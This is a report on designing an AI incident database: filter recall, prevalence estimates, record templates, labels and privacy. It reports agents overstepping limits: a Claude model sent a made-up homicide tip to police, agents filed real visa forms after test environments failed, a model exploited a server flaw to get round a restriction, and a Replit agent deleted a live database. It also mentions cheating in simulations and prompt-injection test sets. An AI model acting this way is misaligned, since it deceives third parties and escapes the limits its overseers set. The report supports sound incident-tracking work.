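To estimate recall, reviewers have to check transcripts that the search did not flag as well as those it flagged. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used this approach on a classifier for posts in which AI agents disclosed details about their owners. Annotators confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts, a precision of 77.2%. They also read 361 unflagged posts and found six disclosures.

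The paper reports those six as a false negative rate of 1.7%. This is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure, not the share of disclosures that the classifier missed, so it doesn't imply a recall of about 98%. Recall also depends on how many posts were flagged and how many were not. Suppose the classifier had flagged 1,000 posts and left 10,000 unflagged. It would have found about 772 disclosures and missed 166, for a recall of 82%. With 100,000 unflagged posts, it would have missed about 1,660, and its recall would be 32%.

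This check is much harder when incidents are rare. In the example of 10 million transcripts, the filter misses 100 true cases among 9.95 million unflagged transcripts, or one in every 99,500. A reviewer who read 3,000 of these at random would almost certainly find nothing. Statistically, finding none in 3,000 rules out only a rate above about 1 in 1,000, so the filter could still have missed as many as 9,900 cases.

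Pinterest's method reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A risk model scores each item, and items with higher scores and more views are more likely to enter the daily sample. The calculation weights each item to offset its chance of selection, so sampling risky items more often doesn't inflate the estimate. Every item keeps at least a small chance of selection, because otherwise the results would exclude anything the risk model missed.

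Suppose that 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 100,000 transcripts that scored just below the filter's threshold. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of these transcripts would find about eight cases, and multiplying by ten would give an estimate of about 80. The other 20 cases would be among some 9.85 million lower-scoring transcripts, and reading a random 10,000 of those transcripts would most likely find none. The method therefore works well for near-threshold cases but poorly for incidents that look nothing like what the filter was built to find.

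Confirmed user reports provide another way to estimate the filter's recall. If users report 50 real incidents and the filter had already flagged 30 of them, its recall for that type of incident is around 60%. This takes little work because users supply the cases, but it measures recall only for the kinds of incidents users report.

### From flags to prevalence

Once a provider knows its error rates, it can convert the share of transcripts it flagged into an estimate of true prevalence. The standard formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models that act as reviewers:

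true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if there were no true cases, and dividing by the denominator scales up the rest to allow for cases the search missed.

In the example, the filter flagged 50,895 of 10 million transcripts, or 0.50895%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.5% leaves 0.00895%, or 0.0000895. Dividing that by the 90% recall minus the false positive rate, or 0.895, gives the correct rate of 1.0 per 10,000.

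If the false positive rate is really 0.505% rather than 0.5%, the estimate falls by more than half, to about 0.44 per 10,000. At 0.51% the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a real rate. Reviewers would have to check more than seven million harmless transcripts to tell 0.5% from 0.505%. Recall affects the estimate far less here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to about 1.1 per 10,000.

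Dobi and colleagues also conclude that when violations are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make many flags wrong. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the reviewing model wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its reviewing model mainly to avoid false positives. It estimates the model's error rates on random subsamples of the same data, because conveniently chosen test examples may be easier or harder to classify than real traffic.

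For rare incidents, it is better to estimate prevalence after human review. If people read the 1,355 transcripts that pass the second stage and correctly discard the 500 false positives, 855 confirmed cases remain. Dividing by the combined recall of 85.5% gives an estimate of 1,000. The false positive rate no longer matters much, and recall is the main uncertainty. If the combined recall were really 70%, the true number would be about 1,220, so the provider should publish a range that reflects its uncertainty about recall.

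Correcting for a model's errors can change the estimates a good deal. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a language model to 2,977 British police incident logs to look for signs that the people involved were vulnerable. When the team corrected for the model's errors using human review, the estimates fell for all four types of vulnerability, because many of the model's less certain flags were wrong.

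The count for each risk category also needs its own correction for classifier errors. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tested a well-known ranking of security risks against a large collection of incidents, points out that a category whose classifier has a precision of 30% will appear to have many incidents even though most of its entries belong elsewhere. If a database ranked risk categories by uncorrected counts, the ranking would partly reflect differences in classifier accuracy.

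No formula can estimate the true rate from a search that finds nothing. The check on the coffee-ordering agent flagged none of the 100 conversations, so both the share flagged and the measured recall were zero. The Rogan–Gladen formula then divides zero by zero, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, the flags contain no information about the true rate.

### Published rates and their denominators

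Providers have published a few rates from real conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Clio, a tool that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers, to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
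|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Conversations | 0.076% |
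| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it | Conversations | 0.048% |

These rates are not comparable because users, conversations and messages are different units. The article *ChatGPT*, on the German technology news site heise, misreported OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users as 0.15% of weekly conversations, and so arrived at 1.2 million conversations about suicide and self-harm. With 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's figure means 1.2 million people, some of whom may have had many such conversations.

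Rates per user are also more sensitive to false positives. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. A person who has 20 conversations in a week then has a 0.2% chance of at least one false flag, more than the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. OpenAI presumably corrected for some of these errors, but its post doesn't include a recall or false positive rate, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

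OpenAI's figures aren't incident rates, because they describe the condition of users rather than the behaviour of ChatGPT. If a suicidal person receives a careful answer and a helpline number, the conversation isn't an incident under any definition in the previous section. OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave 65% fewer undesirable answers in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't report how many such answers there were before or after the update.

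To fill this gap, Mengesha and colleagues extended OpenAI's 0.15% to all US chatbot users and combined it with the shares of good and bad answers in OpenAI's tests. They estimate that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Those totals are probably too high, because OpenAI deliberately tested conversations that were likely to go wrong. OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

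Anthropic's study comes closer to an incident rate because it covers what the model did to the user as well as the user's state of mind. "Severe reality distortion potential" includes conversations in which Claude confirmed delusions or presented invented information as fact. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. According to the study, that would be 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million a day. Of the three grades, most of these would be harmful outputs, while the 0.048% might contain confirmed harms if a person could verify them.

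The study used a two-stage search, and its appendix reports measurements that every such study should publish. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded 78.4% of all conversations before the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the cheaper model also discarded about 12% of those that the stronger model would have rated as moderately or severely concerning, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than reported. The test treated the stronger model's ratings as the truth, so it could not reveal cases that both models would miss.

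The larger weakness is how little the stronger model was checked. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model matched 74% of the 350 ratings exactly and 96% to within one level. Fifty conversations are too few to show whether a model wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 2,000. Over 1.5 million conversations, that error rate would produce about 750 false cases, compared with the roughly 1,140 that the study counted as severe. The published error margins are narrow because the sample is huge, but they account only for sampling error, not for the model's mistakes. A fair reading of the result is that around one conversation in a thousand is severe, give or take a factor of a few.

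### What no provider's search reaches

A provider can search only the logs it has, and the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, receives no logs from those copies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) mentions a University of Toronto demonstration that such models could power a computer worm. If criminals did the same, the only logs would be on computers they controlled. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, so that companies that host or deploy these models would report what the developers cannot observe.

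Searches also can't cover customers who have arranged for the provider to store nothing, or most ordinary traffic once the retention period ends. Anthropic found the January incident in August because it had kept the test transcripts. Under the 30-day default for customers, an unflagged transcript from January would have been deleted months earlier.

A provider can store traffic that some of its filters never checked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that a set of Anthropic's classifiers did not run on exchanges with contractors for 11 months, so those classifiers could not have flagged anything in those exchanges. Providers that contribute to the database should therefore list which filters ran on which traffic and when, so that readers can tell whether a filter found nothing or never ran.

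### Why a rising count may mean better searching

If the number of true cases stays at 1,000 and a provider improves its recall from 60% to 85%, the number it finds rises from 600 to 850. That looks like a 42% increase in incidents, although nothing about the system has changed. Anthropic's count rose from three to four in the same way, because the fourth incident happened before the July report but was missing from it. Each record needs both the date of the incident and the date of its discovery, and trend charts should use the date of the incident.

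More use of a system also produces more incidents. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful conversations about self-harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025, while all conversations in which users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled. If so, chatbots became safer per conversation even though the total harm grew. Engineers need the rate per conversation to judge whether a safeguard works, while a health service needs the total because it has to treat the people harmed.

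To separate these effects, a provider can draw a random sample the same way every month and have the same version of the reviewing model label it. When it replaces the model, it should run the old and new versions on the same transcripts for a while to measure how much of any jump comes from the change. Pinterest treats sudden rises as suspect until staff have relabelled the same items and experts have checked the ones that influence the result most. Dobi and colleagues explain that rises need particular caution because a reviewing model's errors tend to push up the measured rate of rare problems.

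## Writing and labelling each record

After a reviewer confirms an incident, someone has to write a record of what happened for readers who will never see the transcript. The record also has labels, such as a type of cause or a risk category, so that readers can search the database and count incidents of each kind. Facts and labels belong in separate fields, because two careful people can agree on the facts of a case and still label it differently.

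### What existing templates contain

Several organisations have listed what an incident report should contain. The OECD's common reporting framework, from 2025, has 29 criteria and is meant for all countries and sectors. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a shorter list for a future mandatory scheme, which Sidhu and colleagues summarise. The European Commission has templates for serious incidents, including one for the most capable general-purpose models, and a later section covers who has to file them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scheme, built for a catalogue of 487 published cases in which an agent failed, was attacked or turned out to be vulnerable.

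| Template | Purpose | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Comparing incidents across countries and sectors | 29 criteria on the incident, the harm, the people and sector affected, the data, the model and its task |
| CSET components | A future mandatory reporting scheme | Type of incident, nature and severity of harm, technical data, affected people and organisations, context |
| EU template for general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, root cause, the company's response |
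| Ezell and colleagues | Finding out why an agent failed | Activity logs, system documentation and access, information about tools |
| Kumar and colleagues | Comparing published agent failures with security tests | The system and its autonomy, what triggered the event, the agent's role, safeguards, consequences, fix, a supporting quotation |

The OECD, CSET and EU lists give a lot of space to the harm and the people it affected. Companies that work from logs often know little about either, but they can fill in technical details that journalists have to leave blank. The two schemes for agents focus on those details. Kumar and colleagues found that none of the main public collections consistently required all of these details, which include the agent's autonomy, its tools, what triggered the event and whether a safeguard worked.

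An early draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models told companies to analyse the root cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to do this or what information to use. Their framework pairs each possible cause with the evidence an investigator would need to test it. If a coding agent failed to fix a bug, for example, the investigator would check whether the software around the model had passed on all the error messages. Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in a report from what a company should keep and show to investigators on request. A public database could do the same by leaving the transcript with the company and giving the record a reference number that lets an authorised investigator find it.

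Many fields in a long template stay empty. Kumar and colleagues left two fields out of their analysis, the privileges of an agent's tools and the size of any financial loss, because too few sources included them. A minimum record needs only enough information for a reader to identify an incident, compare it with others and judge what might prevent it. Eleven fields cover this: what happened, model and version, setting, tools, evidence, harm, affected parties, dates, cause, fix and confidence.

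Reviewers also need three labels for fields they would otherwise leave blank. "None" means somebody checked and found nothing, "unknown" means nobody has established the answer, and "withheld" means the company knows the answer but has not published it. If reviewers left the field blank in all three cases, readers could take a blank harm field as evidence that nobody was hurt.

### A completed record: the false homicide tip

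In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a Philadelphia police tip form. The model submitted a tip that began "I may have information regarding this case", which ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quoted under its headline. The model added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no such description.

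The record below draws mainly on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | A model submitted an invented witness tip about an unsolved homicide through a live police form, leaving the name and contact fields empty |
| Model and version | Claude Haiku 4.5; exact build unknown |
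| Setting | Automated test by the provider on the live internet |
| Tools | Web access that allowed it to send forms; details unknown |
| Evidence | Anthropic's report, police statements and the tip in the website's records; no transcript attached |
| Harm | None confirmed; the police found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it for investigation |
| Affected parties | Philadelphia Police Department; potentially the victim's family and anyone the tip might have made a suspect |
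| Dates | Sent 18 July 2026; detected 28 September; police told 7 October (police) or 8 October (Anthropic); published 9 October |
| Cause | Anthropic's view: the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The instructions did not rule out sending forms |
| Fix | Anthropic turned off live internet access for internal evaluations and built a tool that blocked this action in a test |
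| Confidence | High for the event, which both sides confirm; medium for the cause |

Under the admission rule proposed earlier, this is a near miss that began in a test, because there is evidence that the tip did not reach investigators.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Separate dates, unlike a single "incident date", show how much of the delay came from each step. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, so a better search of the test transcripts would have shortened the delay far more than faster notification.

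Sources disagree about when the police learned of the tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) both repeat the police's statement that Anthropic notified them on 7 October. Anthropic's report gives 8 October. According to the news site TechCrunch, which Bot Mutiny cites, Anthropic notified the department on the 7th and met with it the next day, so the two dates may refer to different contacts. Keeping both dates in the record, with their sources, is better than choosing one.

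When the record explains why the model sent the tip, it should attribute the explanation to Anthropic. The company has the best evidence about the cause, but it also has an interest in a mild explanation, and it wrote that its view might change with further analysis. The instructions are firmer evidence. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but they did not mention forms in general.

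A record written from these accounts would leave some useful fields empty, including the full prompt, the model's written reasoning, and the number of other pages it visited and forms it sent in the same exercise. Without that last number, nobody can tell whether the model did this once in a hundred runs or once in a million. The record would also omit the homicide victim's name, because a reader does not need it to understand what went wrong.

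### The visa applications and other October cases

A second record would cover 20 visa applications that Claude models submitted through a US State Department website. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one was sent in May and 19 in August, and that officials had processed none of them when reviewers found them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents sent them after practice environments had failed to load. Since the same failure recurred, this is one record with 20 occurrences and separate dates for the first and the last. EconoTimes adds that a different model sent the homicide tip, so the person writing the record cannot simply copy "Claude Haiku 4.5" into the model field.

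This record would also need revising soon after it opened. In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. On 10 October, Fortune still described the website as undisclosed, and Cross named the State Department the next day. The database should change the entry from "withheld" to the department's name and record the change, its date and its source, so that anyone who cited the earlier version can see what it contained.

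The same report covers more serious actions. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview, unable to reach a university tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, exploited a software flaw to run commands on the university's server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. That was internal use and not a test, so the setting field needs at least four values: public deployment, internal use, a test that reached real systems, and a simulation. (Simulations belong on the separate list of test results.)

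Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The visa applications seem to fit, because they came after the practice environments failed. The homicide tip fits poorly, because nothing appears to have blocked the model. Sorting records by behaviour would put the two cases together, since both involve a sensitive form on a real website, but sorting by cause might separate them.

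### Labels for causes

The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. It is simple enough to apply to almost any incident, but even the homicide tip is difficult to label. The entity is the AI, although a human wrote instructions that left room for the action. The timing is harder to label because the tip came months after Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 to the public, but during the company's own test. A reader who saw only the label "post-deployment" would probably think the incident happened while a customer was using the model.

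The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts, is more technical. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it covers the system's goal (such as face recognition), the technology behind it, and the technical failure that caused the misbehaviour. Labellers mark each label as "known" or "potential". For the tip, a labeller could enter web tasks as a known goal and a language model as a known method, but the failure would stay "potential" until someone had examined the transcript.

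Ezell and colleagues look for a chain of causes. They drew on methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an unsafe act back through supervision to the decisions of the organisation. For AI agents they use three groups:

- System factors come from the way people built the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and surrounding software.
- Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a misleading web page.
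- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

All three causes may apply to the tip. The surrounding software let the model send a form to a live website, the task description did not forbid it, and the model may have treated a real appeal for witnesses as practice material. Each cause has its own remedy, and different people may be responsible for each. If the record had room for only one cause, the labeller's choice would partly decide who appeared to be at fault.

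A failure can also appear in one part of a system and originate in another. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents in systems made of several components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. At one company, a scheduled job changed the model that indexed documents without updating the part that handled users' questions. The search began to return irrelevant documents, and the chatbot wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. Someone who read only the transcripts would probably have blamed the language model for inventing facts.

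Paul and Nandy classify each incident by the component boundary where it began. They sort 23 failure modes into five groups. The largest group is retrieval, the search for documents, with 38 incidents. Silent failures, in which the system keeps running but its output is wrong, took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Their sample includes only incidents with a documented root cause, so it probably leaves out many of the incidents that are hardest to explain. A database needs an "unknown" option for the cause, or its labellers will have to guess.

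### The agent classes in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues record the agent's role in an event separately from how the event became public. In 380 of their 487 records the agent itself acted. In 69 it was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in two a tester only elicited a response. Each record also has a disclosure class and a mark for whether a real party suffered a real consequence. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, and that event counts as real harm. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, counts only as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

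| Disclosure class | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed to a vendor or by one | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 184 records, or 38%, but this figure mostly reflects the mix of classes. If security researchers published another 200 weaknesses that had harmed nobody, the share would fall to 27% without agents becoming any safer. A single publisher can also lower the share. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm, but this rises to 31% without the 75 records from one security website, none of which involved real harm.

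If a company changed how it searched its logs, the number of incidents in the database could change even if the number that occurred did not. Each record therefore needs a label for how the incident was found: through a classifier, a user's report, a random sample or someone outside the company. Readers could then compare incidents that were found in the same way.

Comparisons between labels can mislead even when every label is correct. In the registry, real harm occurred in 8% of records about systems that needed a person's approval to act and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This gap doesn't measure the effect of autonomy on harm, because the two groups contain different kinds of records. The approval group consists almost entirely of vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which seldom involve harm to anyone. It contains only two records of attacks in real use or failures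 without an attacker, compared with 33 in the fully autonomous group.

The registry's labels are more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry divides an agent system into twelve parts, and these cases cover three of them. InjecAgent has no cases like the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, so an agent could pass every test and still delete a customer's database unprompted.

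### Labels for harm, severity and confidence

CSET's harm framework first separates tangible from intangible harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, tangible harm must involve observable injury, loss or damage. The framework also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and sorts harm into categories such as physical health, financial loss and human rights violations. The homicide tip caused no tangible harm, but it might have misled an investigation, which a labeller could record as potential harm.

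MIT's domain taxonomy is broader, with 24 subdomains grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harms, and failures of the AI system itself. Sidhu and colleagues ask how well a scheme designed for risks that might arise can classify incidents that have already happened. The tip, for example, could go under misinformation, because its content was false, or under system failure, because it resulted from the model doing something its developer did not want.

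Severity needs its own label. The MIT tracker scores ten kinds of harm separately, so nobody has to decide whether losing a month's wages is worse than having a medical record leaked. US hospitals have long used an index for medication errors that runs from A (circumstances that could cause an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a death). Category B covers every error that did not reach the patient, so a lethal dose that a nurse caught in time gets the same letter as a harmless mistake, although the hospital should worry much more about the lethal dose.

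To avoid this, a log-based database can give each record two scores on the same scale, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that was likely if nothing had intervened. A simple scale might have five levels:

| Level | People | Property and systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | No effect |
| 1 | Passing distress or wasted time | Loss that the owner can soon reverse |
| 2 | Injury that needs treatment, or a lost job or benefit | Lasting loss that the owner can absorb |
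| 3 | Permanent injury, or long-term loss of home or liberty | Loss that closes a business or public service |
| 4 | Death | Loss of a service on which lives depend |

The score for likely harm should reflect the most probable outcome, because a labeller can imagine how almost any error might lead to a death. The false tip would get 0 for actual harm and perhaps 1 for likely harm, since a vague anonymous tip usually wastes police time. The police might well argue for a higher score. They said the lack of a breach did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone who knew about a killing.

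Each record should mark doubt about whether an event happened separately from doubt about how to label it. Kumar and colleagues rate the evidence for 457 records as high confidence and for 30 as medium, usually because they could find only a secondary source. They separately flag 113 records in which the agent's role is debatable, so readers can test how much these cases affect the results. Of the records labelled as actions by an agent, 33% involved real harm. Excluding the debatable records changes the share to 32%, while reassigning them to make it as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27% to 42%.

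The registry admits a case only if it has a public source and a supporting quotation, and it excluded 52 leads that lacked this support. A log-based database cannot apply that rule, because the main evidence will usually be a private transcript. It could instead reserve "high" for cases that an outside investigator or an affected party has confirmed, and use "medium" where readers have only the company's account. This would also give companies a reason to let outsiders inspect their evidence.

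### Using several schemes and keeping their versions

Competing labels cause much less trouble than competing definitions of an incident, because a company's legal duties depend on the definition, while the labels answer different questions. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs the cause, and a public health agency needs the type of injury and the age group. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that one database can use several labelling schemes at once. The AIID does so because it assumes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of its schemes to the whole database. A new database would do better to apply a cause scheme and a harm scheme to every record and leave the rest optional.

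Schemes also change. MIT's domain taxonomy originally had 23 subdomains, and its developers later added one for risks from interactions between AI systems. Suppose a database had already recorded 40 such incidents under "lack of capability". If labellers began to use the new subdomain without revisiting old records, a chart would show interactions between agents rising from zero and capability failures falling, even if both were as frequent as before. But a scheme that never changes becomes outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of technologies drawn up before transformers, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

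Each label should therefore carry the name and version of the scheme, the date, and the person or model that assigned it. When a scheme changes, the database can add new labels and keep the old ones. Kumar and colleagues similarly use separate marks for the codes they added by fixed rules, drawn from a standard list of agent security risks, so that nobody mistakes them for a human reviewer's judgement. They also give each record a permanent identifier and never reassign it, so a citation still leads to the right case after its labels change.

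It also helps to publish the reason for a label, so that a reader who disagrees can at least see where the reasoning went wrong. The OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, covers blackmail and cheating by a model in simulations. The machine-written summary notes that no real-world harm occurred, and a separate passage explains the choice between "incident" and "hazard".

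### Measuring whether labellers agree

Labels are of little use if they depend on who assigns them. The usual check is to have two people label the same transcripts independently and compare the results. Suppose two labellers decide whether each of 200 transcripts shows an incident:

| | Second labeller: yes | Second labeller: no |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First labeller: no | 10 | 160 |

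They agree on 180 of 200 transcripts, or 90%. But incidents are uncommon, so they would often agree even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each labeller says yes to 30 transcripts (15%) and no to 170 (85%). If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and both would say no 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

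Correcting for chance agreement matters most when incidents are rare. Suppose one labeller marks 20 of 200 transcripts as incidents and a careless colleague marks none. They agree on 90% of the transcripts, but kappa is 0. Agreement is also 90% if both labellers mark the same two transcripts, each marks ten that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 178. Kappa is then 0.11, and they agree on only two of the 22 transcripts that at least one of them marked.

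Because kappa depends heavily on how common the incidents are, a database should publish the full table alongside it. It should also give a margin of error, since with 200 transcripts the kappa of 0.61 in the example has a 95% range of roughly 0.44 to 0.77. For severity scores, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 as worse than one between levels 3 and 4.

Published figures for agreement on failure labels look higher than 0.61, but they often measure agreement under easier conditions. The two researchers who coded the incidents for Paul and Nandy reached a kappa of 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. That figure shows how consistently two people can apply the categories after discussing them at length, whereas a database with dozens of contributors depends on how well newcomers can apply them from the written definitions alone. Paul and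 Nandy also cite a figure of 0.88 for a scheme of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems, which Cemri and colleagues developed in 2025.

Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure for the registry. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels. People who check an existing label tend to accept it unless it is clearly wrong, so a kappa calculated from such a review would be too high. The same problem arises when a person reviews a model's labels, so the reviewer should choose a label before seeing the model's.

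Models can match people fairly well on some labelling tasks. Cemri and colleagues found that a language model given examples agreed with human experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77 after correcting for chance. The screenshot study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues had a similar result. These results might not hold for a new labelling scheme or a different kind of log. A model can also be confident and wrong, so ratings of its own confidence, like those the MIT tracker publishes, can't replace a comparison with people.

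A database could have two people independently label a random sample of records, and calculate kappa for each field before they discuss their differences. If a model labels the remaining records, it can also label this sample so that its answers can be compared directly with theirs. Kappa may vary a good deal between fields, since labellers can usually agree on which model was involved but may differ on why it failed. If they often confuse two subdomains but seldom confuse the broader domains, the database can publish counts only for the domains and keep the subdomains as search terms.

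## Protecting the people whose conversations are in the logs

A useful incident record includes dates, the setting, the harm and something about the people affected, but readers can sometimes use these details to identify those people. De-identification means removing or altering details until a record can no longer be traced to anyone. This is harder with chat logs than with most data because people write to chatbots at length, in their own words, and sometimes about things they have told nobody else.

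### What gives a person away

Combinations of ordinary details can identify a user, and they are harder to spot than names, email addresses or phone numbers. Suppose a country has 60 million adults, and a transcript without names shows that the user is a vet (1 adult in 2,000), lives in a certain county (1 in 200) and has a certain illness (1 in 1,000). The country has 30,000 vets. If the traits are independent, about 150 of them live in that county, and the expected number who also have the illness is 0.15. Anyone who knows a vet there with the illness has very probably identified the user.

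Exact quotations add to the risk that someone will identify the user. Misspellings and favourite phrases may match the user's other writing, and a web search may find the same text in a public post.

Logs also describe people who never used the system. Users ask about a boss, a former partner or a patient, and an agent that reads an inbox stores messages from everyone who wrote to that inbox. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reproduces five real medical chats from WildChat, the public set of ChatGPT conversations. The users had agreed to publication, but four of the chats are about children, who had not given their consent.

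Some personal information in chat logs becomes public. Mireshghallah and colleagues, who studied WildChat in 2024, found personal identifiers in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where few people would expect them. They also found that searching for identifiers misses sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences and drug use. WildChat's curators have since removed some sensitive conversations, but they cannot recall copies that others had already downloaded.

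Language models have made it easier to identify people from such details. In January 2026 the researcher Tianshi Li examined 24 interviews with scientists, from a set that Anthropic had published with the participants' consent. Li used widely available models with web search to link six of the interviews to particular scientific works, and in some cases to identify the interviewee. Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish under their own names, but the result shows that identifying someone no longer takes special skills or much time.

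### Deleting details and rewriting the case

The simplest protection is to delete identifiers. Software can do this for millions of transcripts, but it misses some. Annamalai and colleagues had four small language models summarise 100 invented medical chats, with instructions to leave out personal information. Depending on the model, the summary still gave the person's gender in 53% to 63% of cases, the age in 2% to 44% and the disease in 39% to 73%. The instructions mentioned names, locations and phone numbers but not diseases, so the summaries did not clearly violate them, and at least one of the models, Claude Haiku 3, is now old. Even so, a record that includes age, gender and illness has most of what a neighbour would need to recognise the county vet.

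Rewriting the case in new words protects people better, and it suits a database because a record is already a summary. Suppose a 41-year-old midwife on a small island asks a chatbot whether her brother can take two medicines together. The record could say that an adult asked whether the medicines were safe to combine, and that the chatbot wrongly said yes. It would name the medicines, the model version and the month, but leave out the woman's age and job, the island and her brother.

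Removing ages and the exact wording of the question would make little difference to an engineer, but a public health researcher would lose the ages, and nobody outside the company could check whether the wording had led to the wrong answer. If somebody was hurt, the database also has to omit the exact date, because a local newspaper may have reported the death or accident and readers could use the date to identify the person. The company can keep the date in its own files for investigators.

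### How Clio publishes groups instead of individuals

A provider can also avoid describing individuals at all. Clio, the tool that Sharma and colleagues used to study Claude's effects on users, publishes only descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to omit private information.
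2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts. One person with 500 similar conversations therefore cannot form a group.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private information.
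5. Another model audits the summaries, and Clio deletes any group whose summary reveals something private.

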